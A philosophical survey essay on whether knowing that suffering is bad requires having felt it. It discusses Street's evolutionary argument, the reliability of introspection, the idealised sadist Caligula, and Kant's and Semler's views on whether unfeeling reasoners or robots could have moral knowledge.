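Kahane thinks that the badness of pain could be objective even if, as many people would say, pain is bad because we dislike it. In Shepherd and Levy's summary, he takes suffering to consist of pain together with a felt dislike of it. Someone could have the same bodily sensation and not mind it. But when a person does dislike her pain, she feels the dislike, so it is part of her experience. The whole experience can then be bad because of how it feels, whatever further attitudes she has towards it.

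To support this, Kahane asks whether someone could have exactly the same total experience as a person in excruciating pain, yet be in a state that was not bad, or was even intensely enjoyable. He thinks we cannot make sense of this suggestion. If he is right, two people whose experiences are exactly alike cannot differ in how bad their experiences are. Shepherd and Levy point out that it does not strictly follow that suffering is bad *because* of how it feels, but Kahane thinks this is the best explanation.

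A defender of the dislike theory has another explanation. If the dislike is part of the experience, then two people with exactly the same experience will dislike it equally, so it will be equally bad for both of them even if only the dislike makes it bad. But who is right may not matter to how people know that pain is bad. Lee points out that we might dislike pain because it hurts, or it might hurt because we dislike it, and that either way, anyone who knows how it feels could tell that it was bad. Dislike would be a problem for his view only if it had nothing to do with how pain feels. Then someone could feel exactly what a torture victim feels but not dislike it. Lee finds this very hard to imagine, and if it were possible, he would still think the experience bad for her.

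The philosopher Sharon Street argues that the role of dislike in pain creates a dilemma for realists, who think that the badness of pain does not depend on our evaluative attitudes. Hewitt quotes her argument from *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). If a sensation can be a pain even when the person who has it enjoys it, realists must say that it is still bad for her, which is hard to believe. If a sensation is a pain only when the person is inclined to take it to be bad, then its badness depends on her attitude after all.

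Hewitt replies that Street overlooks the possibility that the negative reaction to a sensation is itself a felt quality, which is bad even if no one reacts to it. On this view, a person who suffers from the sensation is in a bad state whatever she goes on to think, while a person who enjoys it is not. Street could insist that a felt dislike is still an attitude, but the dispute would then be mostly about what to call realism, since both sides could agree that the sufferer's experience is bad and that she can tell this by having it.

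### From "bad for me" to "bad, whoever feels it"

Even if a woman learns from how her toothache feels that it is bad, she still needs a reason to care about other people's pain, as the woman with the burnt hand does.

Sinhababu returns to the example of a person looking at a lemon. If other people have exactly the same experience as she does when they look at a lemon, their experiences are bright too, because identical experiences have the same intrinsic properties. Likewise, if her toothache is bad, other people's toothaches that feel exactly the same are also bad. She cannot introspect their pains, but she also cannot introspect the toothache she will have next year, and she does not doubt that it will be bad. How she could know that their pains are like hers is a separate problem.

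This is a good argument that toothache is bad for everyone who has it, but an egoist can grant that. Her neighbour's experience of a lemon may be just as bright as hers without making her own visual field any brighter. She will say that her neighbour's toothache likewise makes things worse for the neighbour and not for her. Sinhababu thinks it is a conceptual truth that a state of affairs is better to the extent that it contains more goodness. That is plausible if the egoist finds plain goodness or badness in her experiences, but it does not follow if she finds only what is good or bad *for her*.

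Hewitt thinks that anyone who pursues less than the greatest total balance of good over bad experience is arbitrarily ignoring some of these experiences. She has a point, because nothing in the feel of a toothache seems to concern whose toothache it is. If its feel is what makes it bad, it is hard to see why it should be bad only from one person's point of view. But the feel doesn't seem to include anything about other people's reasons either. Lee believes that whatever is bad for someone is also bad for the world, but he does not try to derive this from how pain feels. He treats it as a separate view, which readers can reject while accepting the rest of what he says.

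### Street's evolutionary argument

Even if pain strikes everyone as bad, evolution could explain why. Animals that hated cuts, burns and broken bones were more likely to survive and have offspring. In *Strangers to ourselves*, Delon summarises how Street uses this explanation to object to realism. Street argues that we would have come to judge pain bad whether or not it was bad in the realist's sense, because the judgement was useful either way. Realists must therefore say either that evolution led us to the truth by an extraordinary coincidence, or that it gave us an ability to detect moral truths, which Street thinks is bad science. Street still thinks pain is bad, but because we are so strongly against it.

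Kahane thinks that if evolution can undermine any belief about value, it can undermine the belief that pain is bad. Sinhababu disagrees, arguing that natural selection made introspection reliable because animals that could not tell what they were experiencing would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings and died. He thinks the belief that pain is bad is a by-product of this reliable process, so we can trust it even if other moral beliefs have less reliable origins.

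This reply works well for colours and sounds, but it is less convincing for badness. An animal that mistook its yellow experiences for green ones might eat unripe fruit, whereas an animal that was wrong about the objective value of its pains would have done as well as the others if it avoided injuries as eagerly. So natural selection gives us a reason to trust people who say that they are in pain and that it is unpleasant, but it does not obviously give us a reason to trust them about whether the pain is bad in any further sense.

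Lee replies instead that we cannot conceive of pain feeling just as it does without being bad, any more than we can conceive of all the particles in a table being just where they are without there being a table. Street's argument requires us to suppose such a case and ask what we would have believed in it, so the argument fails if Lee is right. But his reply gives no reason to change the mind of someone who is undecided about whether the feel of pain guarantees its badness.

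### Whether introspection is reliable

The philosopher Nicolas Delon attacks the appeal to introspection itself, drawing on Nietzsche's remark that we remain strangers to ourselves. He relies on two other philosophers, Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Carruthers. Schwitzgebel argues that people are surprisingly bad at describing their own experiences. They confuse mild pains with itches, and a football player may sincerely deny that he is hurt. Carruthers thinks that we have no direct access to our own judgements and decisions, and that we work out what we think from our feelings, inner speech and behaviour, much as we work out what others think. In support, he cites experiments in which people sincerely gave reasons for their choices that were not the real ones.

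Most of this evidence is about motives and judgements, or about mild and ambiguous sensations. It does not suggest that a person with her hand on a hot skillet could be wrong about whether it hurts. As Sinhababu notes, even Schwitzgebel concedes that people can reliably tell whether they are in serious pain. Delon also mentions that people in some cultures learn to enjoy the burn of chilli peppers, but they need not be mistaken about their experience, because the burn may no longer be unpleasant for them. Lee could say that the burn is good because of how the whole experience feels.

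Delon has a better argument, which applies even if people make no mistakes about how pain feels. Carruthers allows that we can introspect perceptual states, such as sensations, but a judgement that pain is bad is not a perceptual state. So even someone with perfect access to how her pain feels must interpret it to reach a conclusion about its value, and her interpretation may reflect her culture or temperament. This is a problem for Sinhababu, who says that people recognise goodness in the same way as they recognise brightness. It is less of a problem for Lee, because he does not claim that anyone introspects value. He claims only that a pain's badness follows from how it feels, so that someone who knows how it feels can work out that it is bad.

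Delon reads Nietzsche as also offering a rival account of suffering's value, on which an episode of suffering can be valuable if the person overcomes it and it becomes part of a compelling story of achievement. Its value then depends on who the sufferer is and what happens later, so nobody can discover it by introspecting on the experience at the time. Lee could answer that the suffering is bad in itself and the story is good, but Delon thinks Nietzsche would not regard suffering as a regrettable part of such a story. Nietzsche's view is believable for a marathon runner's exhaustion, but much harder to believe for someone who dies under torture, because her suffering cannot become part of a later achievement.

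Lee also names the philosopher François Kammerer among those who think the fallibility of introspection gives us reason to question whether pain is bad. Kammerer's *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019) concerns illusionism, the theory that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not. If illusionism is true, everyone's introspection is wrong about something as basic as whether their experiences feel like anything, in the sense philosophers have in mind, and it would be strange to keep trusting it about the value of these feelings.

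Lee considers illusionism obviously false, and people who agree with him can ignore this challenge. Others might reply that introspection could be wrong about the nature of pain but right that pain is bad, just as people who wrongly believed that the sun moves round the earth were right that it is bright. A physicalist who thinks that pains exist but only seem to be non-physical can give this reply. It doesn't help Hewitt if illusionism is true, because she identifies badness with a felt quality, which would not exist. An illusionist could still think that pain is bad, for instance because people will do almost anything to escape it, but the physician who has never felt pain could understand that reason as well as anyone.

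### The only route or the most direct one

Lee's central claim is that knowing how pain feels is *enough* to put someone in a position to know that it is bad, whereas the knowledge claim is that it is *necessary*. Lee doubts that a purely functional concept of pain would be enough, but he says that someone who knows pain only as a brain state cannot learn that it is bad by the route he describes. This leaves open whether she could learn it another way.

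Sinhababu's argument leaves room for learning from others that pain is bad, even though he thinks introspection is the only reliable source of moral belief. He says that trusting other people about morality is reliable when what they say is true. If people who have felt pain know that it is bad, they can tell the physician. Someone must have had bad experiences for anyone to know that they are bad, but it need not be the person who learns this. If Sinhababu is right that all moral knowledge starts from pleasure and unpleasantness, this holds for all of morality, whereas Lee's view covers only the value of experiences.

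Feeling matters more on Hewitt's theory, since she thinks we get our concept of badness from bad experiences. She says that nobody could convey the felt quality of badness to someone who had never experienced it, just as nobody could convey colour to a person born blind. A Vulcan could therefore repeat that pain is bad, but would not fully grasp what it meant. But the physician has felt fear and grief, which on Hewitt's view have the same quality of badness as pain. She therefore knows what badness is, and only needs other people to tell her that pain has it too.

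People may be able to learn that pain is bad without suffering. Sinhababu thinks that all experiences lie on a continuous scale from unpleasant to pleasant. A being that had felt only pleasures of varying strength could notice that the weaker ones were worse and imagine going further down the scale, although it might not realise that the scale continues below zero. Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, from approximate to exact. If so, a person who has had nothing worse than headaches may know roughly what torture is like, and so know that it is bad, while greatly underestimating how bad it is.

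## Whether understanding another's suffering requires feeling something like it

The Roman emperor Caligula had a reputation for enjoying other people's agony. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street have discussed an idealised version of him who makes no mistakes of fact or reasoning. This Caligula knows exactly how his victims feel, and the more vividly he imagines it, the more pleasure he takes in it. He agrees that their suffering is bad for them and enjoys it for that reason.

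Someone who thinks other people's suffering doesn't matter is a problem for anyone who believes that suffering is objectively bad. If he has overlooked nothing, the only thing wrong with his attitude may be that the rest of us hate it, and then it is hard to say what the objective badness of suffering amounts to. Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, quotes Street, who describes the "Holy Grail" of secular metaethics as a clear account of the mistake people make when they see the suffering of others as counting for nothing.

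The philosophers Louis Gularte, Emad Atiq and Colin Marshall all think there is such a mistake, and that it is a failure to grasp what the other person is going through. They disagree about what this failure consists of, but each connects the missing insight with having an unpleasant feeling oneself.

### Why nobody can welcome suffering as such

Gularte (2023), in *Suffering is bad*, argues that a sadist who understood everything is impossible. His argument runs as follows:

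1. If people form any attitude to their own suffering just for how it feels, they can only be against it.
2. To understand fully that someone else is suffering, a person must represent that very instance of suffering by means of an experience of her own.
3. So anyone who fully understands that someone else is suffering, and forms any attitude to it as such, must be against it.
4. If everyone who fully understood a state of affairs would be disposed to be against it, that state of affairs is objectively bad.
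5. So suffering is objectively bad.

Gularte uses "suffering" to mean a person's whole experience at a time, including any pleasant parts, and he identifies it partly by how emotionally aversive it is overall. He uses "valuing" something to mean more than believing it to be good. For example, someone who values friendship must be disposed to feel warmly about it, at least sometimes.

Suppose that a widow, while grieving and attending to her grief, tries to value it just for how it feels. If she succeeds, this adds a little warmth to her experience and makes it less awful, so she now values a milder grief than the one she started with. Indifference would also make the grief milder. Being against it would not make it worse, because people who are suffering already mind it. She can still value her grief as a sign of how much she loved her husband, but that is different from valuing it for how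 it feels.

Gularte considers an apparent counterexample, in which a woman seems to value her suffering without reducing it. She is smarting from an insult about her hairstyle while she enjoys a lollipop, and the unpleasantness of her experience outweighs the pleasantness by three to one. A moment later the lollipop is gone, but she has begun to enjoy her suffering as much as she enjoyed the lollipop, so the ratio is the same. Gularte replies that this is a new experience, in which the pleasure of valuing her suffering has replaced the pleasure of the lollipop, and that she could not have valued the earlier experience without making it milder.

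This makes the first premise rather technical. A hermit who came to welcome a misery nine tenths as intense as before would not refute it, because the milder misery is a different experience. This precision matters more when the suffering is someone else's. The widow's grief becomes milder if she welcomes it, but a victim's suffering stays just as bad when Caligula enjoys it. If Caligula's enjoyment makes the suffering he imagines milder, he is no longer thinking of what the victim feels.

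Gularte offers little argument for the step from "everyone who fully understood it would be against it" to "it is objectively bad". He thinks most moral sceptics already accept this step, and deny that anything is objectively bad mainly because they believe a sadist could have full understanding.

### Eliphaz and Bildad

The premise about other people's suffering is more controversial. Gularte begins with Mary, the scientist from the black-and-white room. Suppose she goes outside, sees a blue sky, returns to her room and forgets what blue looked like. She now knows less about blue than she did outdoors. If a vivid memory of the sky comes back to her, she knows more again. He infers that people understand an experience best while they are having it, remembering it or imagining it.

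Gularte thinks it is not enough to have the right *kind* of experience in mind. In his example, the biblical Job bites into an apple that turns out to be mealy, and his friends Eliphaz and Bildad both vividly recall what that is like. Eliphaz attends to his memory and adds, in words, that Job is having an experience of this type. Bildad does not need the words, because the mouthful of apple he imagines stands directly for Job's. Readers of a gripping biography do something similar when they feel what its subject felt. Gularte calls Bildad's image a token phenomenal concept, an experience that someone uses to think about one particular experience.

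Bildad uses an experience of his own to represent another person's, much as someone remembering a burrito from her favourite taquería uses the taste she imagines now to represent the taste she had then. Eliphaz, according to Gularte, might barely understand that other people exist and have experiences.

The two friends do differ, in a way most people know from hearing about an earthquake on the news and then from a cousin who was there. But it is hard to name a fact about Job that Bildad grasps and Eliphaz misses. Eliphaz believes that Job is a separate person who is having this experience, and he could predict as well as Bildad that Job will spit out the apple. Gularte admits that an image like Bildad's can even leave it unclear whose experience it is. Perhaps the same fact only strikes Bildad more forcefully.

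If Caligula thinks about Job's grief as Eliphaz thinks about the apple, he may dislike the grief he is imagining and still be glad that Job has it. If he thinks about it as Bildad does, the grief in his own mind is his way of thinking about Job's, so he cannot welcome one without welcoming the other.

### Indifference as a lack of acquaintance

Atiq relies on Bertrand Russell's idea of knowledge by acquaintance, in which someone with a headache knows the headache regardless of what she believes about it. Atiq defines suffering as a pain together with a felt aversion to that pain. He asks what would happen if Ann were directly aware of the very pain and aversion that Bob feels.

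He answers that Ann would be averse to Bob's pain. An aversion doesn't feel as if it belongs to anyone in particular. Hume reported that when he looked into himself he found heat, cold, pain or pleasure, but never a self that was having them. Even if Hume exaggerated, nothing about how a headache feels seems to tie it to a particular person. So Ann would experience Bob's aversion just as she experiences her own, and would want the pain to stop.

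Atiq thinks two people could conceivably share one headache, and he discusses Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins with a band of neural tissue linking their brains. After a fall while sledging, Krista said she had felt her sister's pain but that it had not hurt her. If she was fully aware of her sister's suffering and did not mind it, Atiq is wrong. But their mother says both girls cried, and he thinks it more likely that Krista felt a milder pain or that the link carried only part of the feeling. He is not sure what to make of the case.

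Nobody else can have this knowledge, so the kindest person lacks it as completely as Caligula does. Atiq accepts this, but argues that lacking something can explain a failure even if having it was impossible. For example, Sam may fail to win the Fields Medal because nobody could have proved the proposition he was working on. Lacking this knowledge may explain why people in general care less about others than they should, but it cannot explain why some people care and others do not, since they all lack it.

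To separate them, Atiq turns to empathy. When Ann is distressed by Bob's pain, she is acquainted only with her own distress. But her distress is unpleasant in the way that awareness of Bob's pain would be, and it can seem to her that she is in contact with his pain. She could end her distress by helping Bob, distracting herself or taking an imaginary anti-empathy pill. Atiq thinks taking the pill would be like wishful thinking, since she would give up apparent knowledge because it was hard to bear. If she helps Bob, she shows intellectual courage, a disposition to preserve knowledge even when it is uncomfortable, out of a desire to know for its own sake. People who stop looking at a lawn out of boredom also lose some knowledge, but boredom is not a vice.

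One weakness of the comparison with wishful thinking is that wishful thinkers end up with false beliefs, whereas Ann could take the pill, still believe that Bob is in agony, and call an ambulance with steadier hands. The account also fits Caligula poorly, because he never looks away. Atiq would have to say that Caligula has nothing to be brave about, since someone who feels no distress does not come close to knowing what his victims feel.

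### Four ways to share a pain

In *I Feel Your Pain*, Atiq and Duncan ask what people could literally mean by that phrase. A person might have the very same pain as someone else, wholly or in part, or she might have a separate pain that feels exactly or somewhat like the other person's.

They think that probably no one can wholly share a single pain with someone else, and that some conjoined twins might be able to share part of one, but the rest of us can't. We also can't have exactly similar pains, because memories, beliefs and personality affect how a pain feels. To feel sunburn exactly as the actor Elijah Wood does, someone would need a mind and body very like his, including his memories of playing Frodo. But two people who burn on the same beach have partly similar pains, and empathy can produce this partial similarity.

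Atiq and Duncan also do not rely on two controversial parts of Atiq's own view: the special kind of knowledge and the claim that in empathy another person's pain seems to be one's own. They start by observing that much of what people know during an experience fades when it ends, as someone notices when tasting an exotic fruit again after a long time. Someone who feels sad with a grieving friend can therefore know details about grief that she could not have retained from her own past losses.

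These two defenders of shared pain concede, however, that people do not need it to appreciate that pain is bad and that suffering is worth relieving. They describe a person who knows that a friend is in pain, and that the pain resembles one she has had herself, but who feels no pain now. They think she could still appreciate both points, but would lack some of the detail and some of the right reasons for helping. She would also fail to give her friend what the philosopher Olivia Bailey calls humane understanding, which many people want for its own sake.

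### The wombat in the trap

Marshall's book *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018) argues that compassionate people get something right about the world that callous people miss. He calls this being "in touch". Someone is in touch with the redness of a rose if the rose is red, she is conscious of the rose itself, and her experience of the rose reveals its redness. If she saw the rose as colourless but happened to see the same red at the tip of her nose, she would not be in touch with the rose's redness.

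Marshall thinks being in touch is worth having even for someone who already has all the relevant beliefs. He would rather be a blind woman who senses a room's layout by echoes than one who knows the layout and can imagine it accurately.

In Marshall's main example, Rahman and Rupert find a wombat struggling to free its leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman, who wants to help, while Rupert steps back and watches with cool curiosity. Marshall argues that only Rahman is in touch with the wombat's pain. On his theory, pains are like commands, so the wombat's pain is like a command to stop what is happening in its leg, and Rahman's distress is like a command to stop the same thing. Marshall also holds that something is objectively bad if everyone in touch with it would feel averse to it, and he concludes that some pains are objectively bad.

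The case of a third man, Ruphurt, is a problem for this theory. When he sees the wombat, he feels excruciating pain in his leg, although he knows the leg is fine. His pain is much more like the wombat's than Rahman's distress is, but it gives him no motive to help. Marshall replies that Ruphurt's experience of the wombat does not reveal its pain, just as the red on the nose does not reveal the colour of the rose. In a 2019 review of the book, Lerner asks why Ruphurt could not connect his pain to the wombat's by believing that the wombat feels like *this*. He would then be thinking about the wombat much as Eliphaz thinks about Job. If that is a good way to understand another creature's pain, feeling something like that pain does not guarantee that one cares about it.

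### How much understanding morality needs

Gularte holds that a person fully understands something only if no other position would be better for knowing it. He acknowledges that this is more understanding than people need for most purposes. By this standard, a survivor of torture does not fully understand torture while she is doing her accounts. But even then she can explain why torture is wrong and judge cases she has never met, which is what moral understanding requires.

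He compares people who judge suffering without feeling it to someone who pontificates about a film he hasn't seen. The comparison is fair, but a critic can review a film the day after seeing it. The comparison therefore suggests that a person should have suffered at some time, not that she must suffer along with everyone she thinks about.

Atiq and Duncan could reply that critics forget things and sometimes need to see a film again. Some moral decisions do depend on details about suffering. A hospital deciding whether patients with kidney stones or those with cluster headaches should wait longer needs to know how bad each condition is. But a doctor who winced along with each patient would only be guessing, and would do better to ask people who have had both conditions.

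Caligula might also have little reason to want this understanding. Blanchard, in his review *Colin Marshall, Compassionate Moral Realism*, imagines a faculty that made him acutely aware of how many blades of grass were on his lawn. He has little reason to want this faculty, even though it would put him in touch with reality. He suspects that being in touch with suffering is important only because suffering already matters morally. If so, the importance of being in touch with it cannot explain why anyone should be moral. He allows that every other explanation may fail in a similar way.

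Atiq answers that knowledge of other people's suffering is not trivial, because it would radically change how we treat them. Caligula may not want to change, but Atiq says he is not trying to reform anyone. He wants to show people who are proud of their indifference that they do not see the world more clearly than the rest of us.

### Whether the simulation has to hurt

Thinking accurately about agony is usually not agonising, just as a map of a mountain can be accurate without being steep. Gularte can agree, because he is concerned only with thoughts in which an experience represents something. But even these may not have to be as unpleasant as what they represent. For example, a man who vividly remembers a humiliation from his schooldays may laugh about it now.

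Gularte argues that Caligula would not understand Job's suffering even if he accurately simulated Job's grief in one part of his mind while enjoying it with another. On this account, both feelings affect how Caligula feels overall if his mind is unified, so his overall state is less aversive than Job's and he cannot use it to represent how bad Job feels. If the two parts were completely sealed off from each other, the part simulating the grief would understand Job's suffering, but Caligula himself would not.

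It is not clear why Caligula has to use his *overall* state. A woman who remembers her burrito while eating toast represents it with one part of her present experience, and the taste of the toast doesn't spoil the memory. If feelings blend in a way that tastes do not, the comparison with memory gives Gularte less support than he suggests. It would also follow that a happily remarried widow cannot fully understand the grief she felt ten years earlier. Gularte could accept this, but he would also have to accept that many contented people have the same shortcoming as Caligula.

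Kind people may also respond to suffering without feeling anything as unpleasant themselves. Lerner cites studies in which the feelings that led people to help were often slightly pleasant. A hospice nurse who sits calmly and warmly beside a dying man wants him not to suffer, but her warmth makes her own state much less unpleasant than his. If Caligula's pleasure prevents him from fully understanding his victims, her warmth should also prevent her from fully understanding her patient. Yet most people would trust her judgement about his care above almost anyone's.

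### Whether more empathy improves judgement

If understanding one person's suffering requires feeling distress, understanding a famine would seem to require feeling an impossible amount of it. Lerner finds it hard even to conceive of a person having, all at once, feelings like those that many others have at different times. Marshall's answer is long-range compassion, in which the intensity of each feeling shrinks in proportion, like distances on a map. Blanchard explains that, for Marshall, someone who wants to relieve the worse of two headaches first is better in touch with the two together than someone who doesn't.

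That seems right, but she first has to find out which headache is worse or, in a famine, how many people are starving. She learns this by asking and counting, and only then can her feelings be in proportion to the suffering. So for large numbers of people, accurate compassion depends on knowledge that she doesn't get from feeling.

Atiq and Duncan mention critics such as the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Kate Manne, who have argued that empathy distorts people's thinking. For example, a father who felt everything his sick daughter felt might be too upset to read the dose on the bottle, and he would probably feel much less for the child in the next bed. Atiq and Duncan answer that the reasons for sharing pain are impartial, because the value of knowing a pain does not depend on the sufferer's gender, skin colour, creed or species. But the critics are worried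 about feelings, and the father's would still be partial. Atiq and Duncan admit that grieving with others can interfere with learning about other things, and leave open how strong the reasons to empathise are.

### Whether the motive is already in the definition

Critics may suspect that these philosophers' argument is circular because their definition of understanding already includes caring. Gularte denies this. How aversive an experience is depends on how it feels, whereas being against something may also involve complicated thoughts, so he is not just saying that people are against whatever they are against. Atiq points out that philosophers defend knowledge by acquaintance for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as explaining what Mary learns when she sees red, so they did not invent it to refute Caligula.

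These replies are reasonable, but they do not remove the difficulty. Atiq includes Bob's aversion in what Ann would be acquainted with, and being acquainted with an aversion, in his sense, means feeling it. The same is true of any other motive. If Ann were directly aware of Bob's fear of spiders, she would fear spiders too, but she would not have learned that they are dangerous. If she were directly aware of Caligula's urge to hurt people, she would feel that urge. So sharing Bob's aversion to his pain would not show that she had discovered that his pain is bad.

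Atiq acknowledges that someone who felt other people's desires would also feel cruel ones. He replies that the needs of others would outweigh the happiness of cruel people, and that cruel desires probably depend on ignorance of the victims' suffering. Both points may be true, but Ann could not learn them just by feeling what everyone feels. Gularte faces a similar problem because he suggests that his argument also works for happiness. If it does, anyone who fully understood Caligula's happiness would have to favour it.

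It is also unclear whose suffering an empathic person wants to stop. Atiq argues that Ann need not be selfish, because she can want to stop *this* pain without having to think of it as hers. That would be a good answer if she were directly aware of Bob's pain, since stopping that pain would help Bob. But in ordinary empathy, the pain she is aware of is her own distress, which the pill would stop just as well as helping Bob would. Lerner raises a related objection to Marshall with an imaginary drug, the Intention-Stopper, which lets people feel compassion but prevents them from acting on it. Someone who took it could be fully in touch with the wombat's pain and still leave the animal in the trap.

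### Someone with nothing to simulate from

Gularte regards suffering as emotional, so he advises readers to think of grief or sadness instead of bodily pain. The physician who has never felt pain has known fear and grief, so she could represent a torture victim's terror and despair in Bildad's way, although she could not imagine the burning pain.

A Vulcan is conscious but never feels good or bad, so on Gularte's view it could never fully understand that anyone was suffering. It also could not be for or against suffering in his sense, because he thinks that both attitudes involve feeling. But he leaves open whether someone who felt nothing about racism could sincerely judge it to be bad. If a Vulcan can make such judgements about suffering, his argument does not rule out that they could be knowledge.

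According to Atiq's theory, neither the Vulcan nor a saint is acquainted with anyone else's suffering, though the saint can at least approximate it. But the Vulcan feels no distress, so it could spend weeks in a burns unit listening to patients without ever being tempted to look away.

It might not be able to learn there that their suffering is bad. Atiq and Duncan describe a person who knows about a friend's pain without sharing it, but that person has felt a similar pain before. They also discuss the philosopher Richard Boyd, who thinks that normal human beings need sympathy to tell how well or badly off other people are. He thinks this is only a fact about human psychology, and that other agents could learn the same things less efficiently, for example by reading psychology books. If he is right, the aid claim is true of this kind of knowledge and the knowledge claim is false. But Caligula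 also knows how badly off his victims are, and the Vulcan would still have to reach the judgement that somebody ought to help people who are badly off.

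## Arguments that morality can be known without feeling

Immanuel Kant thought that people could know by reason alone that they ought to help others. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that the command not to lie holds for all rational beings, not just humans. He concludes that it cannot be based on anything peculiar to human nature, such as our feelings.

### Kant on rational beings

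If Kant is right, the moral law binds even a reasoner who feels nothing. A law can hardly bind someone who has no way of finding out about it, so such a reasoner must also be able to know it. Kant thinks that anyone who reasons can test a plan by asking whether she could will that everybody acted the same way. In his example, a man wants to borrow money by promising to repay it when he knows he won't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the man could not get his loan. He has to know how promises work to see this, but he doesn't need to have ever felt hurt by being cheated.

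It is harder to see how the reasoner could discover a duty to help. Kant considers a prosperous man who would leave other people to their troubles. This man can imagine a world in which nobody helps anybody, but he cannot will it, because he will sometimes need other people's love and sympathy. A Vulcan does not need sympathy, but it may need help with its projects, so Kant's test gives it a reason to help others with theirs. This would include relieving pain, since nearly everyone aims to be free of it. But the argument works better for the adults in the burns unit than for babies, who cannot yet adopt aims in Kant's sense.

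Kant also describes a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, perhaps because he bears his own with unusual patience and expects the same of everyone. Kant thinks this man can still help people out of duty, and that he shows his worth by doing so. But most people do not bear pain as he does, and until he learns this he will underestimate how much help they need.

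It is less clear what would move a reasoner without feeling to act on its moral knowledge. Kant thinks humans act morally out of respect for the moral law, and he says in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) that a being free of all sensibility could not feel this respect. Hess (2018) argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* that Kantian agency does not require consciousness. She thinks firms can act on principles everyone could adopt, give themselves these principles, act out of respect for the law, and draw on insights from empathy where necessary, without having any experiences. But firms consist of people who have felt pain, and presumably these people supply the empathy.

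Other philosophers think we know basic moral truths by intuition. Shepherd and Levy describe a version of this view by Elijah Chudnoff. When a woman comes across a stranger in need, she sees that she is in a position to help, and it also strikes her that there is a duty to help people in need. Seeing alone would not be enough, because a shooting in an alley may look the same whether it is murder or self-defence. Chudnoff's intuitions are conscious experiences, but they need not be pleasant or unpleasant, so a Vulcan, who is conscious but feels no pleasure or pain, could have them. A non-conscious agent would need another way of knowing what is right.

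### Semler's robot

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that even a non-conscious agent could be a moral agent, by which she means roughly that it could act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions. She imagines a team of philosophers and computer scientists who can give a robot many sophisticated capacities but not consciousness. She thinks that the robot could have the four capacities that seem most important for moral agency:

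1. It can act intentionally, on the basis of beliefs, desires and intentions.
2. It has moral concepts, such as wrongness, and other concepts that people use in moral reasoning, such as pain.
3. It responds to moral reasons.
4. It understands why actions are right or wrong.

Semler writes about agency and consciousness, not about knowledge and suffering. But if something that has never been conscious could have moral knowledge and understanding, then suffering isn't necessary for either.

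Semler's argument about action is that many ordinary mental states don't feel like anything. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea may want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. One objection is that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, and perhaps only conscious beings can have beliefs and desires. Semler answers that the most popular theories define belief by what it represents, how the believer behaves, or its causes and effects, and that none of these seems to require consciousness.

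Semler divides responsiveness to reasons into three parts. Suppose Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander, or a slower way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and be able to choose differently if the reasons change, for example if the bystander leaves. According to Semler, the robot could do all this, because there are many ways to find out that someone is or will be in pain. A person can hear the screams, but she can also learn about the pain from someone else, or from knowing what happens in the brain when people are in pain. Semler thinks an agent needs this information, but that it doesn't matter how the agent gets it.

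### The third-person concept of pain

Semler's account of the concept of pain is the part of her argument that matters most to whether moral knowledge requires suffering. She distinguishes a first-person concept, which involves knowing how pain feels, from a third-person concept, which we use to think about others' pain. A vet who wonders whether a limping horse is in pain uses the third-person concept. The robot would lack only the part of the concept of pain that involves knowing how pain feels.

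Semler thinks this is enough. The robot would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad. It would therefore know what its obligations were and how to fulfil them. She compares pain with sandpaper, since people can have a concept of sandpaper without ever touching it. She also points out that nobody fully grasps any concept, so it would be unfair to demand this of the robot.

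One item on her list, that causing pain is bad, is the claim in dispute. The others are facts about what people want and do, and Lee doubts that anyone could work out from such facts alone that pain is bad. Semler could reply that other people would tell the robot, or that it could infer this from a principle, such as that it is bad to do to people what they desperately want to avoid. But this principle is too simple, because a politician may desperately want to avoid losing an election, and it isn't wrong to vote against him. The robot would have to learn a great deal about what people mind, how much they mind it, and when this matters. It might succeed, but Semler has not shown that it would.

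### Hills's six abilities

Semler bases her account of moral understanding on the philosopher Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), which lists six abilities that such understanding requires. Suppose that a man did wrong by leaving his dog in a hot car, because the dog suffered badly and he could easily have taken it with him. Someone who understands why this was wrong must be able to do the following:

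1. Follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong. A reasoner without feeling could do this unless the explanation was "because it feels like *this*".
2. Explain it in her own words. The reasoner could say that the dog was desperate to get out and couldn't. It would know words like "agony" only from other people, but it could use them correctly.
3. Conclude that the act was wrong from the facts about the dog. This needs no feeling if the reasoner already accepts that suffering counts against an act.
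4. Draw a similar conclusion about a similar case, such as hens in an unventilated shed during a heatwave. The reasoner has to notice what the cases have in common, and feelings may help with this.
5. Give the right explanation when told only that it was wrong to leave the dog. The reasoner has to choose the dog's suffering over other true facts, such as that its barking annoyed people. It needs to know which facts matter morally, but not how any of them feel.
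6. Give the right explanation in the similar case. The reasoner has to mention the hens' distress and not just the farmer's lost income, which again requires recognising distress in an unfamiliar setting.

Semler concludes that none of these abilities requires consciousness, because they all consist of reasoning and applying concepts to new situations. This is most doubtful when the reasoner must recognise a kind of suffering nobody has told it about. For example, some antipsychotic drugs cause akathisia, an inner restlessness that patients can find unbearable although nothing hurts. A reasoner taught only about pain, fear and grief might think that a patient pacing the ward was just energetic. But doctors who have felt all three also miss akathisia, and often mistake it for agitation. The doctors and the reasoner would both do better to ask the patient.

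Defenders of the understanding claim may say that these abilities are necessary but not sufficient. Semler discusses the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, who thinks our emotional reactions give us a more complete view of what makes an act wrong but are only one way of understanding it. Semler admits that her robot's understanding might be less rich than ours. This comes close to conceding the understanding claim, if full understanding means the richest possible understanding. But she denies that the robot would need this richness to be a moral agent.

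### Moral zombies

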